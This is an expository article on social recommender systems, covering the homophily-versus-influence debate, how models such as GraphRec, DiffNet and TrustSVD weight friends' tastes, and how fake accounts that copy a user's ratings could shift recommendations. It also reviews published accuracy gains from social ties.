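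Their model predicts whether a person is obese at one examination from four things: the person's own status at the previous examination, the friend's status now, the friend's status at the previous examination, and background traits such as education. Simplified, it is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{person}_{t+1}) = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{person}_t + \beta_2\,\text{friend}_{t+1} + \beta_3\,\text{friend}_t + \dots$$

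Christakis and Fowler read $\beta_2$ as influence and relied on the $\beta_3$ term to account for homophily. To rule out a shared environment, such as a new fast-food restaurant, they compared friendships by who had named whom. They argued that a restaurant would affect both people equally, whichever one had named the other. When only the friend had named the person, the increase was just 13 per cent.

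Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, objected that the two figures are too uncertain to show a difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 6 to 123 per cent for the first and apparently −28 to 68 per cent for the second, so each interval contains the other estimate. Lyons also pointed out that $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so if $\beta_3$ measured homophily, homophily would be making friends less alike.

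Even a reliable difference between directions would not have proved influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people whose hidden trait affected both their friendships and their behaviour, with no influence between them. Each person named one friend, preferring people with a middling value of the trait. In about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, named friends appeared to affect the people who named them more than the reverse.

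Other critics, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, applied similar methods to American schoolchildren and found apparent influence on acne, headaches and height. According to *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?*, allowing for differences between schools shrank the apparent effects on acne and headaches towards zero. Christakis and Fowler replied, as Lyons reports, that these implausible effects were not statistically significant, and offered a simulation to support their method.

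In their 2011 review, Christakis and Fowler concede that the model assumes no homophily on unobserved traits. Controlling for a friend's earlier weight, they acknowledge, cannot fully deal with hidden traits that change over time, for instance if people who privately intend to lose weight seek each other out. They call their "three degrees of influence" rule, the claim that traits cluster as far as friends' friends' friends, "evocative, not definitive". In their defence, they say that the same methods find no spread of some things, such as health screening, and that they have also run experiments in which behaviour did spread. They also partly explain the opposite signs by reading the two terms as a friend's starting weight and the change in it, so that coefficients that cancel would mean only the change matters.

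The critics have the stronger argument about the Framingham data, because the conclusion depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with those data. They have not shown that friends have no effect on weight, and Lyons does not claim to have done so.

### What newer estimators assume

Later methods replace this assumption with others that may be easier to defend. Pham and Sewell (2024), in *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation*, infer people's hidden traits from the pattern of ties, then adjust for those traits. Their method works on data from a single point in time, but only if the network had stabilised earlier while behaviour kept changing, and if the ties reveal the traits well enough. In their simulations, ignoring the hidden traits led to large overestimates of influence.

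*Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) relies on instruments, factors that change one person's behaviour and can affect the other person only through that change. A discount sent to Omar at random might qualify, unless he passes it on to Ruth. *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) studies smoking among school pupils and uses friendships that link a pupil indirectly to people outside their own year group. This reduces the problem of homophily, but hidden similarity can also extend across two ties. The limit that Shalizi and Thomas identified still applies, and *When Interference Graphs Evolve* (2026) cites them when it repeats that extra assumptions are unavoidable.

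### What a false tie lacks

A film service can make use of Omar without knowing whether friends agree because of influence or shared taste. In the example with 1,000 users, a friend's viewing moves the best guess about a user from 50 to 61 per cent, which is right on average whichever cause produced the figures. The cause matters only when something changes. If the service stopped showing friends' activity, for example, the agreement that came from influence would fade, leaving only the agreement that came from shared taste.

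A false tie is such a change. The stranger who befriended Ruth did not do so out of a shared love of films, and has no taste for Ruth to share. Nor has either of them yet influenced the other. In the example, a real friend watches the horror film with probability 0.68 if the user is a fan and 0.32 if not, so seeing the friend watch it roughly doubles the odds that the user is a fan:

$$\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 2.1.$$

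The fake account gives the film top marks whether or not the user would like it. Both probabilities are therefore 1, as is their ratio, so the rating provides no evidence about the user's taste. A service that cannot tell the fake account from a genuine one will still raise its estimate that the user will like the film to 61 per cent.

Genuine ties between people with different tastes do less harm than ties to an attacker's accounts, which all err in favour of the same film. The errors from genuine ties go in different directions, so they partly cancel across many users, and a service that learns from past ratings already allows for how weak the average tie is. *Improving control over unobservables with network data* (2025) uses ties as evidence of unrecorded traits. This depends on linked people being alike, so false ties would undermine it in the same way.

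### If the fake account copies Ruth's tastes

An attacker could get past a filter that discards ties between dissimilar users by making the two accounts alike. Ruth has rated only two films, so if her ratings are public, the attacker could copy them in a minute. The two records would then agree, and the filter would keep the tie.

Copying Ruth's ratings makes the false tie more convincing but gives the service no information it didn't already have from Ruth. Agreement on old films normally helps to predict agreement on a new one because the same taste lies behind both. Here the attacker copied the old ratings from Ruth and chose the new one for profit, so the ratio for the horror film is still 1.

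The objection is stronger if the attacker also chooses whom to befriend. Someone selling a horror film has good reason to seek out horror fans. If the attacker approaches fans four times as often as other users, and both accept equally often, the tie itself raises the probability that a user is a fan from 50 to 80 per cent. The chance that the user would watch the film is then 68 per cent, higher than after a real friend's viewing. A fabricated tie can therefore lead the service to recommend a suitable film. But the service could usually have inferred that the film was suitable from the public ratings the attacker used, and the tie gives this film an unearned advantage over other horror films.

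Copying may also help to create the tie. The website Wang and colleagues studied suggested friends based on users' collections, and showed visitors to a profile which items they and its owner both liked. On such a site, Ruth might accept the stranger because they seem to share her tastes. Her acceptance would then be ordinary homophily, even though the stranger had faked the evidence of shared tastes.

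Once Ruth has accepted, her new friend can influence her. If she shifts her ratings towards the friend's, the two accounts will agree more, and a service that weights ties by agreement will give this one more weight. Genuine friends on the book site shifted by only about 0.05 stars for each star of difference, so a false friend would probably need to share many items with her before the effect was noticeable.

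## How models turn a tie into a prediction

A recommender that uses ties needs a rule for how far a friend's taste should shift its estimate of a user's taste. The plain average that put the horror film at the top of Ruth's list is the crudest rule. Published models use more refined rules, and how much a false tie can affect recommendations depends on their details. Older models extend matrix factorization by changing the loss function. Graph neural networks, which became popular from 2019, mix friends' embeddings directly into the user's.

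### A penalty on the distance between friends

Ordinary matrix factorization adjusts embeddings until their dot products match the known ratings. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems with Social Regularization*, added a cost for friends whose embeddings are far apart. In the better of their two versions, training minimises

$$L = \frac12\sum_{\text{known } r_{ij}} (r_{ij} - u_i\cdot v_j)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\sum_{f\in F_i} s_{if}\,\lVert u_i-u_f\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2\Big).$$

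Here $r_{ij}$ is user $i$'s rating of item $j$, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their embeddings, and $F_i$ is the set of user $i$'s friends. The first term is the error on known ratings. The second is the squared distance between friends' embeddings, multiplied by $s_{if}$, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly the two have rated items, and by $\beta$, which sets how much ties count overall. The third keeps the embeddings small so that the model does not fit the quirks of a few ratings.

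If all other embeddings stay fixed, the best $u_i$ is the one at which the slope of $L$ is zero:

$$\sum_j (u_i\cdot v_j - r_{ij})\,v_j + \sum_f w_{if}\,(u_i-u_f)+\lambda u_i=0.$$

The weight $w_{if}$ is $\beta s_{if}$ for a one-way tie. A mutual friendship appears in the loss twice, once from each side, so its weight is $2\beta s_{if}$. Solving for $u_i$ gives

$$u_i = \Big(\sum_j v_j v_j^{\top} + \big(\lambda + \textstyle\sum_f w_{if}\big) I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_j r_{ij}v_j + \sum_f w_{if}u_f\Big),$$

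where $I$ is the identity matrix. The right-hand bracket adds up the evidence from the user's ratings and friends, and the left-hand one divides by the total weight of that evidence.

The balance is easier to see if every embedding is a single number and every item's number is 1. The user's embedding is then also the predicted rating. With $n$ ratings, the formula becomes

$$u = \frac{\sum_j r_j + \sum_f w_f u_f}{n + \sum_f w_f + \lambda}.$$

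Each rating has a weight of 1 and each friend has a weight of $w_f$, while $\lambda$ acts like an extra friend whose embedding is zero. The table shows the shares for a user with one friend, $w_f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| User's own ratings | Share of own ratings | Share of the friend | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1/1.1 = 91% | 9% |
| 1 | 48% | 1/2.1 = 48% | 5% |
| 2 | 65% | 1/3.1 = 32% | 3% |
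| 20 | 95% | 1/21.1 = 5% | 0.5% |

If the friend's embedding rises by one star, the prediction rises by 0.48 stars for the user with one rating and by 0.05 for the user with twenty. Having more friends reduces each friend's influence, but less than one might hope. Ruth, with two ratings and five friends, would get 70 per cent of her embedding from friends, including 14 per cent from the stranger.

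*Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Social Recommender Systems*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, derives the same dependence for embeddings of any length. In its formula, the effect of strengthening a tie is proportional to the similarity weight times the gap between the two embeddings, divided by a matrix that grows with each item the user has rated. If a friend's embedding were identical to Ruth's, the gap would be zero and the friend would not move her, however strong the tie.

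### What the ratings leave open

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues set the tie weight $\beta$ far below 1, at 0.01 for Epinions, a consumer review site where members list the reviewers they trust, and 0.001 for Douban, a Chinese site for rating films, books and music. Raising $\beta$ beyond a certain point made the predictions worse. In the one-number example, a tie weight of 0.01 against a single rating would give the friend a share of 1 per cent.

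But Ma and colleagues used embeddings of ten numbers, and a rating constrains only some combinations of them. Return to the two tastes in Ruth's embedding, suspense and gore, and suppose that both films Ruth has rated are bloodless thrillers whose number for gore is zero. Neither rating then carries any information about her taste for gore, so the rating term drops out of that part of the equation. Only the friend and the pull towards zero remain:

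$$u_{\text{gore}} = \frac{w}{w+\lambda}\,u_{f,\text{gore}}.$$

The fraction is 0.01/0.011, or 91 per cent, with the Epinions setting of $\beta$, a perfect similarity score and the paper's own value of $\lambda = 0.001$. It is 0.002/0.003, or 67 per cent, with a mutual tie and the Douban settings. A tie too weak to override even one rating can therefore determine most of what the ratings leave undetermined.

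This explains better than the simple table does why users with few ratings are vulnerable. Two ratings can constrain at most two of the ten dimensions of taste, and the model fills in the other eight from the user's friends. Hundreds of ratings of varied films leave almost nothing to fill in. The average Epinions user in the data had rated 12 items, barely more than the ten numbers the model has to estimate for each user. An obscure horror film is a good product for an impostor to promote to Ruth, because none of her ratings suggest she would dislike it.

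When a user has several friends, the model divides the open part among them in proportion to their tie weights. If Ruth's five ties have equal weights, the stranger supplies a fifth of that part, as in the plain average.

### Similarity as a brake

The similarity weight $s_{if}$ is supposed to reduce the pull of friends with different tastes. Ma and colleagues tested two ways of calculating it. One treats the two users' ratings of the items they have both rated as lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

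$$s_{if} = \frac{\sum_j r_{ij}r_{fj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_j r_{fj}^2}}.$$

With only one item in common, this formula always equals 1. If Ruth gives a film one star and the stranger gives it five, it yields 5/(1 × 5), a perfect match. The other measure, a correlation that allows for some people rating more generously than others, then depends only on whether each person rated the item above or below their own average, so neither measure works as a brake for the users who most need one.

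Hu and colleagues use the cosine over all items, counting an unrated item as zero, which rewards a particular kind of imitation. Suppose Ruth gave her two films five and four stars. The stranger copies both ratings and adds five stars for the horror film. Omar happens to agree exactly with Ruth on both films, but has also given four stars to thirty others. The similarities are

$$s_{\text{stranger}} = \sqrt{\frac{41}{66}} \approx 0.79, \qquad s_{\text{Omar}} = \sqrt{\frac{41}{521}} \approx 0.28.$$

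The impostor counts nearly three times as much as Omar, a real friend with identical opinions, because Omar's long record makes him look less similar to Ruth. The attacker still faces a trade-off, since each rating added for profit lowers the impostor's similarity to Ruth. A stranger who copied her ratings and added no others would score 1 but would have little to promote to her.

The choice of weight makes little difference to prediction accuracy for ordinary users. Setting every similarity to 1 raised Ma and colleagues' prediction error by less than 1 per cent, so a designer who considers only accuracy has no strong reason to look for a similarity measure that resists copying.

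The penalty has another weakness on services with one-way ties, where an attacker normally gains little by following someone who does not follow back. The distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, and the slope of the loss includes the people who trust Ruth as well as those she trusts. On a service that used the published formula, a stranger could therefore shift her embedding just by declaring trust in her, without her approval.

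### Three other uses of ties in matrix factorization

SoRec (2008) factorizes both the tie table and the ratings table, using the same user embeddings for each. Ruth's embedding therefore also has to help predict her ties, so a new tie changes it even if the friend has never rated anything. *TrustSVD* (Guo, Zhang and Yorke-Smith, 2015) describes SocialMF (2010) as a revision of SoRec in which trusted users help form the user's embedding instead of contributing to the predicted item ratings. *DiffNet++* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2020) groups SocialMF with Ma and colleagues' model because both add a social term to the loss.

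TrustSVD puts trusted users into the prediction itself. It predicts user $u$'s rating of item $j$ as

$$\hat r_{uj} = \mu + b_u + b_j + q_j\cdot\Big(p_u + |I_u|^{-1/2}\sum_{i\in I_u} y_i + |T_u|^{-1/2}\sum_{v\in T_u} w_v\Big).$$

The first three terms are the overall average rating, an adjustment for generous users, and an adjustment for popular items. The item's embedding $q_j$ then multiplies the sum of the user's own embedding $p_u$, a vector $y_i$ for each item the user has rated (the set $I_u$), and a vector $w_v$ for each person the user trusts (the set $T_u$). Because the model divides the trust vectors by the square root of the number of trusted people, rather than by the number itself, the social part can grow as the user trusts more people. Five trusted users with identical vectors count 2.2 times as much as one.

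A user's own record can still correct the social part, because training adjusts $p_u$ until the predictions fit the known ratings. Go back to single numbers and item factors of 1, write $s$ for the social part and $\bar r$ for the user's average rating, and ignore the other terms. If $s$ stays fixed, the best $p_u$ leads to the prediction

$$\hat r = \frac{n\bar r + \lambda s}{n+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the social part's share is 100 per cent for a user with no ratings, 9 per cent for a user with one and 0.5 per cent for a user with twenty. TrustSVD sharpens the contrast by penalising the embeddings of users with few ratings more heavily. Guo and colleagues do this because such embeddings easily fit noise, but it also gives $p_u$ less freedom to offset a bad friend's influence.

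In other respects, TrustSVD is harder to exploit than the distance penalty. Its social sum covers only the people Ruth trusts, so it excludes a stranger who merely trusts her. The vector $w_v$ is also separate from the embedding that the model learns from $v$'s own ratings. The model trains $w_v$ to improve predictions for people who trust $v$ and to reproduce the record of who trusts whom. The stranger's top rating for the horror film therefore does not directly change the vectors in Ruth's social sum, though it can still alter the film's embedding, as a fake rating can in any recommender.

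### Attention over friends

According to Sharma and colleagues, the field moved from matrix factorization to neural networks because the older models could not capture the non-linear patterns in ties and ratings. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks for Recommender Systems* (2021) groups social models mainly by how they pass information along ties. Some use a fixed rule, such as an average, while others use attention, learning how much each neighbour should count.

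GraphRec, which Fan, He and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Graph Neural Networks for Social Recommendation*, uses attention. It first describes each user by their ratings. A small neural network combines the embedding of each rated item with an embedding for the number of stars, so that a hated film and a loved one produce different vectors. GraphRec takes a weighted average of these vectors and transforms it to get $h^I_o$, a description of user $o$'s taste in items. Then it combines the descriptions of Ruth's friends:

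$$h^S_i = \sigma\Big(W\sum_{o\in F_i}\alpha_{io}\,h^I_o + b\Big), \qquad \alpha_{io} = \frac{e^{a_{io}}}{\sum_{k\in F_i} e^{a_{ik}}}.$$

GraphRec learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Another small network calculates the score $a_{io}$ from the friend's description $h^I_o$ and the user's own embedding. GraphRec then feeds $h^S_i$ and the user's own item description $h^I_i$ into a further network and uses the resulting embedding for predictions.

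Attention can reduce or increase the influence of a false tie. With equal scores, each of Ruth's five friends has a weight of 20 per cent. If the stranger's score is one point below the others, its weight falls to 8 per cent, and if it is one point above, its weight rises to 40 per cent. Training sets these scores so that predictions match known ratings, but it doesn't test whether an account belongs to a real person. If friends with records like the stranger's have usually helped predict the ratings of people with Ruth's tastes, the stranger will get a high score.

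The formula limits the protection further. The exponential is never zero, so attention cannot remove a tie completely. The weights add up to 1, so if a user's only friend is an impostor, that friend gets a weight of 1, whatever the score. GraphRec could then reduce the harm only in the final network, by relying less on the social description.

Each film also counts for more in a short record. The stranger who has rated only the horror film has an item description based entirely on it, while Omar's blends 32 films. If the stranger copies Ruth's two ratings to look more like her, the horror film makes up only a third of a plain average of the three. The attacker faces the same trade-off between resembling Ruth and pushing the film as under the similarity weight, but doesn't know the learned scores.

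In social regularization, each extra rating a user gives adds weight to their own ratings relative to their friends' influence. GraphRec removes this safeguard by averaging the user's ratings before combining them with information from friends, so two ratings and two hundred produce vectors of similar size. The final network might learn to distinguish a vector based on many ratings from one based on few, but the formula does not require it to.

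### Diffusion through several layers

GraphRec looks no further than a user's direct friends. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *A Neural Influence Diffusion Model for Social Recommendation*, argued that influence does not stop there, because friends have friends of their own. Their model, DiffNet, starts from an embedding $h^0_a$ that combines a learned vector for user $a$ with any profile data, and then updates everyone's embedding several times:

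$$h^{k+1}_{S_a} = \text{Pool}\big(h^k_b : b\in S_a\big), \qquad h^{k+1}_a = s\big(W^k\,[\,h^{k+1}_{S_a},\,h^k_a\,]\big).$$

In each round, DiffNet first pools the current embeddings of $S_a$, the users whom $a$ trusts. It then joins the result to $a$'s own current embedding and passes both through a learned matrix $W^k$ and a non-linear function $s$. After $K$ rounds, it adds the average embedding of the items $a$ liked and takes the dot product of the sum with each candidate item's embedding.

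Wu and colleagues found that average pooling usually gave better results than max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position of the embeddings. Average pooling is also safer, because under max pooling one account with a very high value for gore would set that position for Ruth no matter how many real friends she had.

A small example shows how far the influence of a false tie can spread. Ruth has four real friends, including Omar, and accepts the stranger as a fifth. The stranger has no other ties. Omar's four friends are Ruth, Lena and two other people. Suppose each layer gives equal weight to a person's current embedding and the simple average of their friends' embeddings. DiffNet would learn this balance, but fixed weights make the arithmetic easier to follow.

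In the first layer, the stranger is one of Ruth's five friends and supplies a fifth of her social signal, which is a tenth of her new embedding. The stranger doesn't affect Omar yet, because this layer uses Ruth's old embedding to update his. In the second layer, Ruth's new embedding supplies a quarter of Omar's social signal, which is an eighth of his embedding. The stranger therefore contributes an eighth of a tenth, or 1.25 per cent, of Omar's embedding.

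| Person | Ties away from the stranger | Stranger's share after one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Omar | 2 | 0% | 1.25% |
| Lena | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Ruth's share stays at 10 per cent because two changes cancel out. Her first-layer embedding contributes half of its 10 per cent, and the other half comes from the stranger's embedding, which is now half Ruth's.

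If everyone except the stranger starts with the embedding (1.8, 0.8), the earlier average of Ruth's friends, the heist thriller begins 0.2 points ahead of the horror film. For the stranger's embedding, (0.3, 1.8), the thriller is 3.3 points behind. The order therefore flips once the stranger's share exceeds 0.2/3.5, or about 5.7 per cent. The share is above that level for Ruth and below it for Omar, so only Ruth's list changes. If a separate fake account had befriended each of Omar's four friends, and each of these friends had four real friends, the fake accounts' combined share of Omar's embedding would be 5 per cent. That is almost enough to change his list, even if he had accepted no fake requests himself.

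Signals also pass between friends of friends in social regularization, as Ma and colleagues point out, because each person's embedding pulls on their friends' embeddings. But the signal weakens as the person in the middle rates more films. Suppose the tie weights are those in the one-number table, Omar has twenty ratings, and Ruth is tied only to Omar and the stranger. The stranger's share of Omar's embedding would be about 1.2 per cent if Ruth had rated two films and 0.02 per cent if she had rated 200. The fixed averages in the graph example pass on 1.25 per cent in both cases. Training can offset part of this by adjusting Ruth's starting embedding, but the update itself does not account for how many films she has rated.

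Adding layers thus spreads a tie's influence to more people but weakens it. Douban users had 13 friends on average, so if a typical user accepted one friend request, a two-layer model would expose 14 people, the user and their 13 friends. A third layer could add up to 156 more. DiffNet was most accurate with two layers and less accurate with three, so tuning for accuracy happens to limit this spread. Its largest gains over a model without ties came among users with fewer than 16 records, who also have the least data of their own to offset a false friend's influence.

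DiffNet++, from the same research group, adds attention to this layered design. It updates a user's embedding from three sources: their previous embedding, their friends and the items they have used. It learns how much weight to give each neighbour within a source and each source overall. Wu and colleagues wanted to allow for both people who follow their friends and people who keep to their own tastes. That could protect an independent-minded user with a long history, but Ruth's two ratings give the model little basis for judging how independent she is.

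DiffNet++ also lets information pass between users who have no social tie. In its combined graph, information travels from a user to an item and then to the item's other users, so a fake account that rates one of Ruth's films is two steps away from her even if they aren't friends.

### Simplified propagation

Later models removed much of this machinery. LightGCN, a recommender without social ties, dropped the learned matrices and non-linear functions, and simply passed embeddings back and forth between users and items. Liao, Zhou and colleagues, in *SocialLGN*, adapted it for social recommendation. *An Examination of Implicit Trust and Influence in Social Recommendation* describes the result as light propagation on the rating graph and the social graph simultaneously. In such models, the update along ties has the form

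$$e^{(l)}_i = \sum_{f\in F_i}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i}\sqrt{d_f}}\;e^{(l-1)}_f,$$

where $d_i$ and $d_f$ are the numbers of friends that user $i$ and friend $f$ have. Only the starting embeddings are learned.

The square roots keep embeddings from growing with the number of friends, but they also make a friend's weight depend on how many other friends that person has. Suppose Ruth has five friends, four real ones and a stranger, and each real friend has 20 friends. The model gives each real friend a weight of $1/\sqrt{5\times 20} = 0.1$. The stranger's weight depends on how many people have accepted the stranger's friend requests.

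| Stranger's number of friends | Stranger's weight | Share of Ruth's social signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only Ruth) | 0.447 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.100 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 10% |

These shares assume embeddings of similar size. A fake account that befriends only Ruth supplies more than half of her social signal, while one with a hundred friends has half the share it would have under plain averaging. The formula gives the largest weight to an account with a single friend, which a moderator would probably find suspicious. An attacker who wants to influence many people strongly would do better with many accounts that have one or two friends each than with one popular account, though this requires creating many more accounts.

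### What current models keep

Graph neural networks have become the mainstream approach, according to *A social recommendation model based on adaptive residual graph convolution networks*. *Contrastive Learning Augmented Social Recommendations* (2025) still applies the simplified update to both graphs, and averages the embeddings from all layers to get the final ones.

PULSE, the 2026 model by Choi and colleagues that does without a learned embedding for each user, recombines several older parts. It describes every friend by the items they have used, much as GraphRec does, and then adds up the friends:

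$$h^S_u = \sum_{v\in F_u}\frac{s_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u}\sqrt{d_v}}\;h^I_v.$$

The weight $s_{uv}$ measures how similarly two users behave, an idea Ma and colleagues used in 2011. The square roots come from light propagation. A copied record and a short friend list could therefore each increase a false friend's influence, and their effects would multiply. The formula covers only direct friends. Choi and colleagues mix its result with a vector for the user's communities, in proportions that vary by user, and then run LightGCN on the ratings alone.

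PULSE also stops training from changing the item embeddings through the social sum. But it has no equivalent of TrustSVD's $p_u$, the personal vector that training can shift to cancel out what friends contribute. Ruth's own history can affect her embedding only through the LightGCN step, where the items she has used modify it.

Multi-layer diffusion survives in SSC-Loop, a model for networks that record distrust as well as trust, which Wang, Chen and Song (2026) present in *Signed-Graph Recommendation as Structural Consistency Maximization*. It passes trust, distrust and ambiguous ties through separate channels so that the signals do not blur. The old distance penalty survives in it too. For each pair of users who trust each other, the loss includes

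$$1-\cos(e_u,e_v),$$

which is zero when their embeddings point in the same direction. A different term pushes apart users who distrust each other.

SSC-Loop differs from the earlier designs mainly in that it changes the tie table between rounds of training. It deletes ties that fit the current embeddings badly and adds new ones between users whose embeddings are close. Deleting ties could cut off a fake account that copies a user's record poorly. Adding them creates a risk that the older models did not have, because a fake account that copies Ruth's record well enough might receive a trust tie to her that she never agreed to. Wang and colleagues restrict new ties by capping the number per user and rejecting those that would create contradictory patterns of trust and distrust, but an account with few connections would easily pass both checks.

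## How much accuracy social ties add

Services use social ties to make recommendations more accurate, at the risk that a false tie will reorder someone's recommendations. Most papers on social recommenders report a gain in accuracy, but its size depends heavily on the comparison. The gain is often 5 to 10 per cent over a basic recommender without ties, but many social models are less accurate than the best recommenders without ties. The gains are clearest for new users such as Ruth.

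Researchers usually measure accuracy offline by hiding some of the records in a dataset, training a model on the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. For ranked lists, recall@20 is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the model's top 20, and NDCG@20 is also higher when those items are nearer the top.

### The early case for ties

Fan and colleagues tested GraphRec, which uses attention to weigh each friend's influence, on data from the review sites Ciao and Epinions. The table gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical gap in stars between predicted and actual ratings, with large errors counting more.

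| Model | Uses ties | Error on Ciao | Error on Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMF, a plain matrix factorization | No | 1.124 | 1.213 |
| NeuMF, a neural network | No | 1.062 | 1.148 |
| Ma and colleagues' social regularization | Yes | 1.085 | 1.170 |
| SocialMF | Yes | 1.050 | 1.133 |
| GCMC+SN, a graph neural network | Yes | 0.993 | 1.071 |
| GraphRec | Yes | 0.979 | 1.063 |

GraphRec's error is 7 to 8 per cent lower than that of NeuMF, the better of the two models without ties, but the two differ in much more than their use of ties. Replacing plain matrix factorization with NeuMF cuts the error on Ciao by 5.5 per cent without using ties, and NeuMF beats social regularization on both sites. The next-best model after GraphRec, GCMC+SN, also uses ties, so GraphRec's lead of about 1 per cent over it reflects a better design rather than the value of ties.

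Fan and colleagues also removed the social part of GraphRec, which made its predictions worse on both sites. They show the size of the drop in accuracy only in a chart. They give figures for a separate test, in which the model used which items people rated but not how many stars they gave. This raised the error by 3.5 per cent on Ciao and 2.6 per cent on Epinions.

### Removing only the ties

*Leave No One Behind* (Li and Zhou, 2025) compared five social models with versions that had only the social part removed. Social ties improved recall@100 in all 15 comparisons. The gain was 6 to 13 per cent on Yelp, where people review local businesses, 1 to 9 per cent on Ciao, and 20 to 66 per cent on the photo-sharing site Flickr.

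This is good evidence that ties carry useful information, though a better model design can improve accuracy more than ties do. On Ciao, a model called MHCN found more of the hidden items without ties than any of the other four models found with them. Ties also reduced the share of the catalogue that the model recommended to anyone in 12 of the 15 comparisons. For DiffNet on Yelp, that share fell from 40 to 17 per cent.

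*Combining social relations and interaction data in Recommender System with Graph Convolution* (Tran, Snasel and Nguyen, 2025) reports less consistent results. It compares pairs of similar models, one with social ties and one without, on Gowalla, a location-sharing network, and three other sites. The table shows the change in recall@20 from the model without ties to the one with them.

| Without ties → with ties | Gowalla | LibraryThing | Ciao | Epinions |
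|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization → SocialMF | +7.0% | +4.4% | +9.4% | +51% |
| LightGCN → SocialLGN | −5.7% | −3.5% | −8.8% | −32% |
| LightGCN → SEPT | +3.5% | −0.7% | +2.6% | −8% |
| Tran and colleagues' own model | +5.1% | +4.4% | +0.3% | +26% |

SocialLGN was less accurate than LightGCN on every site, but the friends' data may not be the cause. SocialLGN merges that data with the user's own through extra matrices and a non-linear function, and its accuracy improved considerably when Tran and colleagues removed both. SEPT differs from LightGCN in its training method as well as its use of ties. The last row is the only one where ties are the sole difference, and they improved accuracy there on every site, though barely on Ciao.

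The dramatic Epinions figures are based on very few correct recommendations. The dataset has only 1,497 users, and the published precision scores imply a total of about 66 for LightGCN and 45 for SocialLGN.

Tran and colleagues also added social ties alone to a LightGCN-style model. Recall rose by 6.4 per cent on Gowalla but by only 0.8 per cent on LibraryThing, a book site, where NDCG fell by 1.8 per cent. They explain that friends matter more on a location network such as Gowalla, whereas LibraryThing's social network is a secondary feature for private messages. Gowalla's users also had about three times as many ties each, which could account for part of the difference.

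The accuracy gain also depends on how a recommender uses social ties. In *Recommender Systems with Characterized Social Regularization* (2018), one earlier social method scored 13 per cent higher on NDCG@10 than a standard ranking method that ignores social ties, while another scored 3 per cent lower on the same data.

### How much friends have in common

A tie can improve a prediction only if friends' choices resemble each other. *Friends, Strangers, and the Value of Ego Networks for Recommendation* (2013) identified this clustering of preferences as a main reason why social data help. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Low Homophily in Social Recommendation*, measured it with a homophily ratio. If $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the sets of items that two connected users have chosen, the ratio for their tie is

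$$h_{ij}=\frac{|V_i\cap V_j|}{|V_i\cup V_j|},$$

the number of items both chose divided by the number that either chose. The ratio for a whole dataset is the average over all its ties.

| Dataset | Average ratio | Items in common if both users chose 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 0.1026 | About 9 |
| Douban | 0.0425 | About 4 |
| Yelp | 0.0154 | 1 or 2 |

Most individual ties have a ratio close to zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks have low homophily, but a tie with a low ratio can still be useful. The average Yelp user in their data chose about 12 of 14,284 businesses. If everyone picked 12 at random, the average ratio would be about 0.0004, and friends overlap roughly 35 times as much. The true advantage of friends is smaller, because strangers also overlap more than random picks would when they choose the same popular businesses. Jiang and colleagues don't give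 a ratio for unconnected users, which would show how much smaller the advantage is.

To test whether the ratio matters, they built networks of about 600 LastFM users with different levels of homophily. DiffNet and MHCN became more accurate as the ratio rose. But the ratio is a poor guide to which services should use ties. Yelp has the lowest ratio of the three services, yet ties still improved every model that Li and Zhou tested on another sample of Yelp data.

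Jiang and colleagues' method, SHaRe, deletes ties between users with dissimilar embeddings and adds the same number between the most similar users. It improved NDCG@10 by an average of 2.8 per cent on LastFM, 3.9 per cent on Douban and 5.6 per cent on Yelp. But SHaRe derives the added ties from users' choices of items, so a service could create them without knowing who anyone's friends are.

### Against the best models without ties

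Choi and colleagues compared their 2026 model, PULSE, with seven models that don't use social ties and six earlier models that do. They used the same data splits for every model and tuned each one. The table shows NDCG@20.

| Model | Douban-Book | Yelp | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, without ties | 0.1058 | 0.0568 | 0.0352 |
| Best model without ties | 0.1220 | 0.0653 | 0.0369 |
| Best earlier social model | 0.1167 | 0.0618 | 0.0388 |
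| PULSE | 0.1330 | 0.0706 | 0.0421 |

The measured gain from social ties depends on which model without ties is used for comparison. The best earlier social model scores 9 to 10 per cent higher than LightGCN, which doesn't use ties, on all three datasets. Compared with the best model without ties, it scores 5 per cent higher on Epinions but 4 per cent lower on Douban-Book and 5 per cent lower on Yelp. Three of the six earlier social models scored lower than LightGCN on all three datasets.

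Choi and colleagues had corrected flaws in the published code of DSL, RecDiff and GDMSR. DSL and RecDiff had used the test data to decide when to stop training, so the test was not independent of the training. GDMSR had used the validation and test data to choose examples of items that users had not picked. The corrections may explain part of the three models' poor results, though Choi and colleagues also changed other settings.

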